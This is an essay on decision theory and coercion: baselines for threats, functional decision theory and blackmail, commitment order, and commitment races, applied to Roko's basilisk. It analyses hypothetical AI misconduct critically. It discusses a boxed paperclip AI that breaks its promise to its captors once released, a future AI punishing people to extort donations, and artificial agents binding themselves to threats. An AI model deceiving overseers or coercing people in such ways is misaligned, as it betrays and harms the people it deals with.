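Philosophers have worked on this question since 1969, when Nozick published both Newcomb's problem and an essay on coercion. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, that essay began a long line of work that explains coercion by comparing the victim's situation with a baseline. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* lists some of Nozick's conditions for coercion: the coercer knowingly threatens to do something if the victim acts in a certain way, this makes the act a substantially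 worse choice for her, and the coercer makes the threat in order to stop her. These conditions don't define what counts as threatening.

In one answer, Hillel Steiner compares how good three outcomes would be from the target's point of view: she complies ($a$), she does not comply ($b$), and nobody proposes anything ($n$).

- In an offer, $a>b=n$. She gains by complying and loses nothing by declining.
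- In a threat, $n>a>b$. Complying is better than not complying, but she would rather have heard nothing.
- In a "throffer", $a>n>b$. She gains by complying and loses by declining.

Mechanical blackmail is a threat on this test, since the three values are −\$1,000, −\$1,000,000 and zero. The Bob on LessWrong's page, who rewards Alice if she leaves him money and punishes her if she doesn't, is making a throffer if his reward is worth more to her than the money. *Coercive Offers*, which sets out Steiner's test, objects that a proposal can be an offer even when the target would rather turn it down, as when someone offers you \$1 for your car. The test is easy to repair on this point, but it is much harder to settle what $n$ is.

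Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from an ethics course, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed what the handout calls a subtraction baseline. A LessWrong user has suggested a similar test, asking whether you would regret ever having met the other person. You would regret meeting an extortionist, but not someone who sells you something you badly need.

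Nozick sometimes used a moral baseline, as *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out. Suppose a slave-owner who beats a slave every day proposes to spare him tomorrow in return for some service. Compared with a normal day this is an offer, but the owner has no right to beat anyone, so Nozick counts it as a threat. In another case, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for \$20 now demands that the addict also do something unpleasant. Although the supplier has no duty to sell drugs, Nozick counts this as a threat too, because here he compares the demand with the normal course of events.

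In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a forum post, Stuart Armstrong applies the same idea to decision theory. He gives conditions for extortion, comparing each outcome with a default where the extorter does nothing:

1. The extorter does best if the victim surrenders.
2. The victim would prefer the default to surrendering.
3. Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than dropping it, and worse than the default.
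4. If the extorter does carry it out, the victim also ends up worse off than in the default.

The last condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining, where each side constantly threatens to walk away, but doing so only returns both to the default.

Armstrong thinks the conditions are clear but people disagree about the default. In 1962, the United States took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union took it to be that countries could station missiles with their allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey. When a company in a declining industry wants to cut wages, the union treats the old wage as the default and the managers treat staying profitable as the default. A photographer who follows an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures is a blackmailer. If the couple wandered into a shot of somebody else, he might say he is charging for the favour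 of not using it.

Looking at what the threatener stands to lose doesn't settle the matter either. *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong's account of a model of Yudkowsky's, has a Countess whose lover, a Baron, commits himself to revealing their affair unless she pays him. Revealing it would ruin him too, but if she pays he never has to. Defining blackmail as an act that would leave someone worse off unless it changed what another person did is too broad, because it also covers what most people would call sharp trading. Suppose the Countess owns one of a pair of winged sandals, and the Baron buys the other, which he doesn't want, to sell to her at a high price. He loses money unless she buys it. She would have bought the sandal herself if he hadn't got there first, so she may even regret having met him.

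Another LessWrong user suggested a way to tell extortion from trade that fits functional decision theory better. In extortion, the target is better off if others know that she won't respond, and in trade, she is better off if they know that she will. A blackmailer won't send a letter to someone known to refuse, and nobody brings silver to someone known never to trade. The test replaces the vague idea of a default with how the other side's behaviour depends on the target's policy, which the theory already takes into account.

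Functional decision theory's advice doesn't always agree with people's sense of what they are owed. A reader of Schwarz's blog post proposed an example, which Schwarz helped to tidy up. Fred has walked a neighbour's dog for an agreed \$20, but the neighbour usually pays only half. This time she works out that Fred's decision theory would make him give back \$9 if she paid in full and then asked for it. This amuses her so much that she pays the whole \$20, and later she asks for the \$9. If Fred follows functional decision theory, he returns it, because he ends up with \$11 instead of \$10. She has made him an offer if we compare the deal with her usual behaviour, but she is keeping \$9 of his wages if we compare it with what she owed him.

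Roko's agent meets Armstrong's conditions if the default is that the agent leaves everybody alone. It would gain most if people gave in, the donor would rather keep her money and face no threat, and punishing her would leave them both worse off. Someone who thinks people have a duty to give could use a moral baseline and say the agent is enforcing a debt. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat that blurs the line in this way. But that doesn't help the agent much because, as Armstrong notes, you can extort someone into treating you fairly, and whether a donor owes the money is a separate question from whether punishing her would make her pay.

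### Refusing some of the time

Ordinary bargaining shows why people might not want to reject every demand they dislike. Two people have a \$10 pie to divide. One demands a share, and if the other rejects the demand, neither gets anything. If the second person thinks an even split is fair, she could reject any demand above \$5. The demander then has no reason to ask for more, but if he honestly believes \$6 is his fair share and demands it, they both get nothing.

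Yudkowsky's remedy is to accept an unfair demand some of the time. If the demander asks for \$6, the target accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The demander then gets slightly under \$5 on average, less than the \$5 he would have got by asking for half. In general, the target accepts a demand for $x$ dollars, where $x$ is more than 5, with a probability just under $5/x$.

| Demand | Chance that she accepts | What she expects to get |
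|---|---|---|
| \$6 | 83% | \$3.33 |
| \$7 | 71% | \$2.14 |
| \$9 | 56% | \$0.56 |

The demander expects slightly less than \$5 in every row. The target does better than she would by always refusing, and still gives nobody a reason to make an unfair demand. When he asks for \$6, they still lose the whole \$10 about one time in six. She also has to decide by a random draw that he can't foresee, since otherwise he would make the demand only when he knew she would accept.

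The method can extend to threats. A threatener who leaves the target alone gets nothing from her, so the target has to keep the expected value of threatening her below zero. Let $g$ be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and $C$ what it costs to carry out the threat if she doesn't. If she gives in with probability $q$, threatening her is a losing policy when

$$qg<(1-q)C$$

or $q<C/(g+C)$. In mechanical blackmail, the threatener stands to gain \$1,000 and lose \$1,000,000, so the target could pay 99.9% of the time and still make blackmail not quite worthwhile. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has an example in which carrying out the threat is much cheaper. One person has a button that would destroy another's \$10,000 at a cost to herself of \$500, and demands \$1,000 not to press it. The target can now afford to give in only a third of the time. If the threat comes anyway, she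 loses about \$7,000 on average, against \$1,000 if she simply paid.

Partial refusal is therefore most useful against people who would suffer badly from carrying out their threats, and the agent in Roko's case would not. In the earlier example, the later agent gains 100 from help and loses 10 by punishing. A target who wouldn't have helped without the threat must then give in less than 9.1% of the time to make the threat worthless. If the agent loses only 0.1 by punishing, she must give in less than 0.1% of the time, which is almost the same as always refusing.

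### Schwarz's dollar

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory's answer to blackmail is insane. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer \$1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be blackmailed again, so refusing would not deter other blackmailers. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options.

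He agrees that being someone who refuses would be useful. He also accepts that one can sensibly compare agents over their whole lives, and that refusers may then do better because fewer people blackmail them. But among people who have actually received the demand, those who pay do far better. The dispute is over whether to judge policies or acts, and he concedes that neither side can prove its answer from neutral premises.

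A reader called James objected that Schwarz had the theory wrong, because functional decision theory will recommend paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer can make mistakes. James is right. If ruin is as bad as losing \$1,000,000, the table above shows that the theory recommends paying \$1 when the blackmailer's error rate is above one in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could be more accurate than that without being perfect, and the theory would then recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar. That seems right, although requiring such accuracy makes the example much less realistic.

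Schwarz also finds the theory's reasoning odd. To evaluate refusing, the functional agent considers a world where she would refuse, but in almost all of that world's likely histories no letter arrives and she refuses nothing. So she judges an act mainly by situations in which nobody performs it. In ordinary English, "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true, so Schwarz concludes that the agent must be considering what would happen if the theory recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if she refused. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should say so.

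The LessWrong user dxu tried to make the reasoning more intuitive by pointing out that, in the story, the person reading the letter could be real or only imagined by the blackmailer as she decides whether to send it. If you would pay, you are almost certainly real, but if you would refuse, you are probably part of a forecast that led her not to send the letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. A simulation detailed enough to have experiences might give him some reason for doubt, but a blackmailer who just knows his character could predict his choice without simulating him.

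Yudkowsky and Soares accept that refusing to give in after the letter has arrived is an odd conclusion. They argue that the functional agent doesn't regret her way of deciding, whereas the causal theorist would pay to bind herself against following hers. Even on receiving the letter, the functional agent doesn't wish she could switch to causal decision theory for the day, because she thinks an agent who switched at that point would get more letters.

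Schwarz describes another way to get the benefits of refusing. In his example, a woman called Stormy might blackmail a man called Donald. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both publicly disgraced than pay her, causal decision theory tells him to refuse. Stormy can foresee this as easily as she could foresee the choice of an agent who follows functional decision theory. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have protected people from blackmail in this way, by giving them pride and a taste for revenge.

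James objected that this proposal confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them, which makes it impossible to compare decision theories. He has a point about method, but the proposal could still be correct about people. Another problem, which he didn't mention, is that unless a bad enough threat can outweigh her pride, a proud person will refuse every demand that offends her, even when the blackmailer's predictions are so inaccurate that refusing is bad policy.

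### What a donor gains by refusing

A blackmailer chooses her victims, so someone who would refuse benefits by not being chosen. In Roko's scenario, the potential donor gets no blackmail letter, and the agent would judge everyone who had known about it. Someone who refuses to donate is therefore safe only if the agent doesn't punish people who refuse.

Suppose that giving would make her completely safe. Let $r$ be the chance that the agent exists and punishes someone with a policy of refusing, $H$ the harm of the punishment, and $c$ what she would lose by giving. She should refuse if $rH<c$. This reverses premise 5, except that $r$ here applies to a settled refuser, and it may be much lower than the chance for someone who might have given in. An agent that can tell the two apart gains nothing from a policy of punishing settled refusers, because the threat could never have moved them.

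An agent that can't tell settled refusers from people who would give in has to choose one policy for everybody. In the earlier example with 1,000 targets, the threat raises the number who help from 100 to 500, so punishing is worth 45,000 to the agent and leaving people alone is worth 10,000. These values barely change if one of the 500 becomes a settled refuser, and an updateless agent would punish her along with the others who didn't help. A target facing such an agent might do better to give in, even if she follows functional decision theory.

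She has a better case for refusing if other donors reason as she does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's voting example, ten people must each spend \$1,000 to reach a polling booth, and each will receive \$1,000,000 if all ten vote. Causal theorists who know that the others are causal theorists stay at home. Functional agents who know that the others share their reasoning all vote, because each sees that the group will reach the same conclusion. Similarly, a donor whose reasoning is linked to other people's can count their refusals along with her own. If 319 of the 500 refused together, only 181 would help, and the policy of punishing would be worth 9,910 to the agent, slightly less than leaving everyone alone.

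A group that large is unlikely to share one line of reasoning. People who give money because the idea frightens them are not running the same computation as a functional agent who has worked out a policy on threats, so she can infer little about their choices from her own refusal. Fewer people also need to refuse when the threat is weak. If the threat raised the number who help only from 100 to 190, nine more refusals would make it not worth carrying out.

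## Which side's commitment comes first

A donor with a settled policy of refusing is safe from an agent that takes her refusal as given and punishes only when it benefits from doing so. Under premise 6 of Roko's argument, she can't rely on this. If the agent's policy is logically first, she has to take it as given when she decides, even though she decides long before the agent exists. Each side wants the other to adapt. Timeless decision theory doesn't specify which side has to, as Yudkowsky had admitted about a year before Roko's post.

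### Where the theory stops

In 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that his theory works only when the other agent's decision depends solely on your choice in that situation. This is true in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's response to each choice is stipulated, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, where it follows from symmetry.

Outside these cases, Yudkowsky ran into a regress. Predicting that the other player will cooperate gives you no reason to cooperate, since you could do better by defecting. You have a reason only if she will cooperate if and only if you do. She wants the same assurance about you, so whether she meets your condition depends on whether you meet hers. Symmetry ends the regress when the players are copies, but he knew of no general way to end it when they have different choices to make.

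In Roko's case, the two positions aren't symmetrical, because the donor decides whether to give money and the agent decides whether to punish. The agent's response to a settled refusal also can't just be stipulated, because that is the point in dispute.

Suppose the agent's rule is to threaten only people who would give in, and the donor's rule is to give only if the threat is real. Both rules are satisfied if the agent threatens and the donor gives, and also if the agent doesn't threaten and the donor keeps her money. Which outcome occurs depends on which side takes the other's choice as given. Some other pairs of rules can't both be satisfied, as when two people play rock-paper-scissors and each has the rule of playing whatever beats the other's move.

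Updateless decision theory has the same gap. Its supporters on LessWrong discussed a game in which one player decides whether to cheat another, who then decides whether to punish the cheat, even though doing so leaves him worse off. An updateless victim would punish, because a cheat who could predict this would have been less likely to cheat. But the cheat can reason the same way and resolve to cheat whatever the victim would do, expecting him to foresee this and realize that punishing her is pointless.

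So the game has an equilibrium where she never cheats and he would always punish cheating, and another where she always cheats and he never punishes. Game theorists commonly rule out the first by requiring his plan to be best from every point the game could reach, including the point where she has already cheated. An updateless agent doesn't accept that requirement, so both equilibria remain. The dispute over premise 6 is the same, with keeping one's money in place of cheating.

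### Chicken

The usual illustration of moving first is Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, both get 0 if both swerve, and each loses 10 in a crash. A driver then does better by going straight only if she thinks the other is less than 10% likely to go straight. If she throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view, the other driver knows she will go straight. He would lose 10 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so he swerves.

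She gains an advantage only if he takes her choice as given, whether or not she acts first. Removing the wheel yesterday gains her nothing if he doesn't know about it. But if he can predict with certainty that she will go straight, her choice comes logically first even if she hasn't touched the wheel yet.

A LessWrong user pointed out that a driver in a game of chicken can defend himself by wearing a blindfold. If he can't see whether the other driver has a steering wheel, she has no reason to throw it away. Yudkowsky's 2010 advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail works in roughly the same way. But the blindfold helps only if the other driver knows about it. If both drivers throw away their wheels because each believes the other is watching, they crash.

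### Whether the weaker mind moves first

In the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai proposed that the logical order of decisions depends on who can simulate whom. Suppose Ann can work out exactly what Ben will do, but Ben can't do the same for Ann. Ben can then treat Ann's decision as conditional on his, while Ann has to take his decision as given. So Ben, who has the weaker mind, moves first.

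Premise 6 is false under this proposal. A vastly superior agent could simulate the donor, but she couldn't simulate it, so her refusal would come first and the agent would have to accept it. A defender of Roko could reply that she doesn't need to simulate the agent to know its policy. But if each can work out the other's policy, Dai's rule doesn't determine whose commitment comes first.

Yudkowsky disliked the proposal because it penalises intelligence. In games like Chicken, moving second is a disadvantage, so Ann would be worse off for being able to simulate Ben. He argued that a rational agent shouldn't regret having more computing power or knowledge, because she can always leave them unused. He calls an agent who does regret them reflectively inconsistent. He also thought that if both sides want to move first, probably neither will, and that the solution won't involve a fixed order.

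Dai answered that a timeless agent can't always choose to use less computing power. Its opponent may reason the same way and use less too. The opponent may also distrust the agent, because he can't check how much it is really using. A player who plainly lacks the power doesn't have this difficulty, and Dai was troubled that the theory seemed to let stupid players win. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that it did. He said the core of a timeless decision takes very little computation, and an agent too weak even for that can't follow the theory.

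Moving second is sometimes better. It helps to see the other player's hand in rock-paper-scissors or to know an enemy's plans in war, and in haggling each side may prefer the other to name a price first. But with threats, as in the game of Chicken, each side wants the other to be the one that adapts.

Dai also gave an example in which extra computing power harms both players. Two similar updateless agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Ordinarily the second player can still cooperate, because she doesn't treat the move she sees as settled. But if she has enough computing power to deduce that move exactly by reasoning alone, she is no longer uncertain about it. It then no longer seems to depend on her choice, so she defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Dai had no remedy and added the problem to his list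 of unsolved problems. The example counts against any claim that the theories of the time met Yudkowsky's standard.

### Answering a policy of refusal

In 1984, Derek Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker case, wrote about the order of threats and refusals. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he has a bomb. He forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to blow up the island. She can free herself by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats, because he would then gain nothing by making them.

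Parfit notes that this works because the man had "foolishly" not threatened to ignore such a change in her. If he had already made himself into someone who would set off the bomb even if she ignored threats, her change would come too late. But she might have made herself ignore that threat too, before he made it. Either side can have an earlier commitment to disregard the other's, and this regress could continue without end between Roko's agent and its donors.

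At the end of the story, the man forgets that she has changed, demands a coconut and threatens to use the bomb. She refuses, and he blows them both up. Parfit thought it was rational for her to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to refuse him the coconut. Even so, he thought that if everyone could read everyone else's dispositions, each person would probably do best to be trustworthy and to ignore threats. This is very close to Yudkowsky's equilibrium of accepting good deals and ignoring blackmail, and it depends on the same assumption that people who make threats will notice who ignores them.

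### Dai's tournament

Dai also proposed the tournament in which a timeless agent does best by submitting a causal program. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The two timeless programs already entered cooperate whichever kind you submit. A causal program therefore earns 6 per game while they average 2.5, and a timeless program would earn 5.

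If the timeless programs might instead defect to deter causal entries, as Yudkowsky suggested, the comparison is between whole policies:

| | They cooperate regardless | They defect if you submit a causal program |
|---|---|---|
| You submit a causal program | You get 6, they get 2.5 | Everyone gets 1 |
| You submit a timeless program | Everyone gets 5 | Everyone gets 5 |

This is a threat in the full sense, because carrying it out reduces your payoff from 6 to 1 and the programs' own from 2.5 to 1. It also aims to influence which agent somebody creates, and Yudkowsky suggested it in August 2009, eleven months before Roko's post. The programs gain 2.5 if the threat works and lose 1.5 if it fails, so it is worth making when more than 37.5% of entrants would change their submission in response. Unlike Roko's agent, these programs already exist and have access to the entrant's code before they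 act.

The entrant can resolve to submit a causal program whatever the others do. If the others take that as given, they do better by cooperating, which gets them 2.5. The table therefore has two equilibria, at the top left and the bottom right, and Dai asked how anyone was supposed to choose between them.

He tried changing the game so that the entrant would clearly come first. In one version, the timeless programs' starting beliefs included the entrant's code but no information about the entrant. Yudkowsky replied that the programs might infer that someone had chosen that code for a reason. In another version, most entrants were causal agents from the start, so a timeless agent could turn herself into a causal one and hide among them. A threat to punish her would then apply mostly to entrants who had never been able to respond to it. Another commenter answered that the more agents hide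 this way, the more suspicious every causal program looks. The agents would then have to divide a limited opportunity to go first among themselves.

Yudkowsky compared the causal program to a piece of cardboard with "D" for "defect" written on it. If nobody chose the letter for a purpose, the cardboard goes logically first, because it can't respond to anything. But it also can't adapt to other problems, and winning sometimes doesn't make it rational. Dai's entrant had chosen the cardboard because she expected the timeless programs to cooperate with it. She was reasoning about their response, so claiming that her choice came first assumed what she needed to prove.

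This is a good reply to the entrant, but it applies equally to threateners. An agent that adopts a policy of punishing because it expects donors to give in is also reasoning about their response, so it has no better claim than Dai's entrant to be logically first. The same is true of a donor who adopts a policy of refusing only because she expects the agent to leave refusers alone.

Another reader imagined a population of timeless agents in which a child is born with a random mutation that makes him a causal reasoner. He looks like everyone else, so his neighbours cooperate with him in one-off dilemmas, and he defects and does better than they do. Nobody chose the mutation with the neighbours in mind. The human counterpart would be a donor who, like Schwarz's proud man, refuses out of temperament, whether or not refusing deters anyone. Her commitment has a better claim to come first than that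 of someone who has calculated that refusing is a useful policy.

Yudkowsky left the matter open, saying the real issue was that his theory was incomplete about logical order. He wondered whether the answer might involve choosing at random, as in ordinary games where both players move at once, but he hadn't developed the idea. He compared the subject to throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken and said he wouldn't try such things in real life with what he understood then. So when Roko posted his argument, the theory it relied on didn't determine whether an agent's threat comes before a target's refusal or after it.

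### Commitment races

If going first is so valuable, agents may rush to do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this danger for agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies who will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate. Because they are also cowards who give in to credible threats, even unjustified ones, whichever agent commits first can control the other.

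"First" again refers to the order in which agents commit and learn about each other, not to clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the others while making its own choices, and at each stage it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. This rewards committing before learning much about the others. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned and thought more before committing, but each one gains by committing early. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo thinks deciding when to do it is especially risky.

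The worst outcome is that both sides commit without knowing the other has, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. This can happen even if both only mean to defend themselves. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial agents go to war when they meet because each has resolved to punish bullies heavily, but they use different standards of fairness. One counts it as bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

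These standards can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose two people are dividing \$10, but one of them can't take more than \$5. The Nash solution gives them \$5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, \$10 and \$5, so it gives them \$6.67 and \$3.33. If each insists on the solution that gives them more, each could sincerely regard the other as a bully over the \$1.67 difference.

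Kokotajlo considers the objection that costly fights and threats are fairly rare among people. He replies that people are bad at making binding commitments, whereas an artificial agent might make one by altering its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and luckily for everyone, she couldn't keep that commitment. He once resolved to be updateless from then on and was later glad that he hadn't been able to. He says commitment races might be a serious problem, but he isn't certain that they would be.

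Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He would refuse an unfair demand just often enough that it isn't worth making, and an opponent can't get around this by committing earlier. He had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect. He recommended the same doubt about commitment races, especially if the reasoning concludes that the less intelligent agent wins.

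One critic answered that an opponent can use Yudkowsky's method too. Suppose you are dividing a \$10 pie and consider \$5 a fair demand, but your opponent considers \$6 his fair share and punishes you according to how far your standard is from his. Either he adapts to you and asks for \$5, or you adapt to him and let him take \$6. Each of you has the same argument for holding firm. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently intelligent agents would let the result depend on who thought one step further ahead. The critic agreed that an agent could behave as Yudkowsky recommends, but asked why most would, since their behavior depends on what they believed early on. An agent that initially believes that most others predict it and adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn.

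Others pointed out that an agent that never gives in can still be hurt, even though it can't be exploited. The threatener may have committed to the threat when it looked worthwhile, and then carry it out against someone who was never going to give in. Roko's agent would be in this position if it had overestimated how many people would help. Refusing first in her own reasoning therefore protects the donor only if the agent's policy responds to her refusal.

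In later comments Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's treatment of unfair demands into a decision theory, and was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution existed. Kokotajlo expected truly rational agents to cope, but worried that people would build simpler ones. He suggested that an agent could avoid thinking about what its adversaries might commit to until it had a better theory of bargaining, an approach that resembles the driver's blindfold.

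### Soares on cooperation without kindness

Soares argues that agents who follow these theories cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. He considers it a misunderstanding to expect them to treat one another well because they cooperate with their copies and keep their promises to drivers. Such an agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes if somebody fills them both regardless of what she will do, and she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

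His main example is an artificial agent that wants only paperclips, locked in a box by people who hope to trade with it. They will release it if it would give them half the universe in return. They look at its code, can't fully follow it, and guess there is a 50% chance it would keep its word. They decide that is good enough and let it out. But they would have made the same guess and released it even if it were going to cheat them. Since its release didn't depend on its honesty, it has no reason to be honest, and cheating gets it twice as many paperclips.

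Roko's agent wouldn't punish a donor out of resentment or loyalty to a theory, and it wouldn't spare her just because she reasons as it does.

Soares also imagines people threatening such an agent by promising that, if they ever gain the upper hand, they will run many copies of it and make the copies suffer unless it has cooperated. He expects the agent to ignore them, because agents that give in to threats attract more threats. If the people justify their plan by saying it might work, he thinks they have already lost. To influence the agent, they would have to be willing to carry out the threat even knowing that it had achieved nothing.

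He presents this as a fairly strong guess about the agents that actually exist, not as a theorem. How one of these agents treats a rock depends on who else she might meet. Suppose 10% of her opponents are rocks that always cooperate, and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs in Dai's tournament, she gets 5 by cooperating with everyone. If she would defect against rocks, the others defect against her, and she averages 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. She should therefore cooperate with the rock. Similarly, giving in to some threats could be the best policy in some populations. The donor's case for refusing depends partly on what other threateners are like, which she knows very little about.

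### Recent work on commitments

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier models in which players can bind themselves before a game starts. In one model from 2010, each player's commitment can depend on the others' commitments, which can make cooperation stable, as it does for programs that read each other. But because commitments refer to other commitments, there may be infinitely many possible ones. Players also have to reveal their strategies or code, which may be impractical, and their commitments may turn out to be incompatible.

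*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum essay from April 2025, argued that an agent can easily resist another agent's influence if it makes its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, its author found what might be a fatal flaw in the argument. He kept the weaker claim that his method can stop a slight overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

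Much of the newer work is also about limiting the damage when commitments clash. Suppose two artificial agents can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may make the demand before either learns of the other's. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni recommends that such agents change how they bargain in ways that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. These changes can make conflict less damaging without giving either side more bargaining power or requiring them to agree on what is fair. He warns that agents may still fail to adopt them, for example because they have already made binding commitments that rule them out.

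One way to do this is to replace the original game with a milder one that has the same structure. In the game of Chicken above, the possible payoffs are 1, 0, −1 and −10. Halving them and then adding 0.5 gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −4.5, so no outcome is worse for anyone and a crash is much less bad. Every difference between payoffs is halved, so the drivers should play exactly as before. If only the crash became milder, they would have more reason to go straight. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) constructs such a substitute for a version of Chicken with an extra option to concede, using binding agreements about moves and payments. The players don't need to agree on how they would have played the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards.

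These methods could reduce the harm from a failed threat, but they don't change bargaining power, so they don't determine whether a threat or a refusal comes first. The binding agreements in the 2026 paper also require the players to commit jointly before the game, which Roko's donors can't do with an agent that won't exist until after they have chosen.
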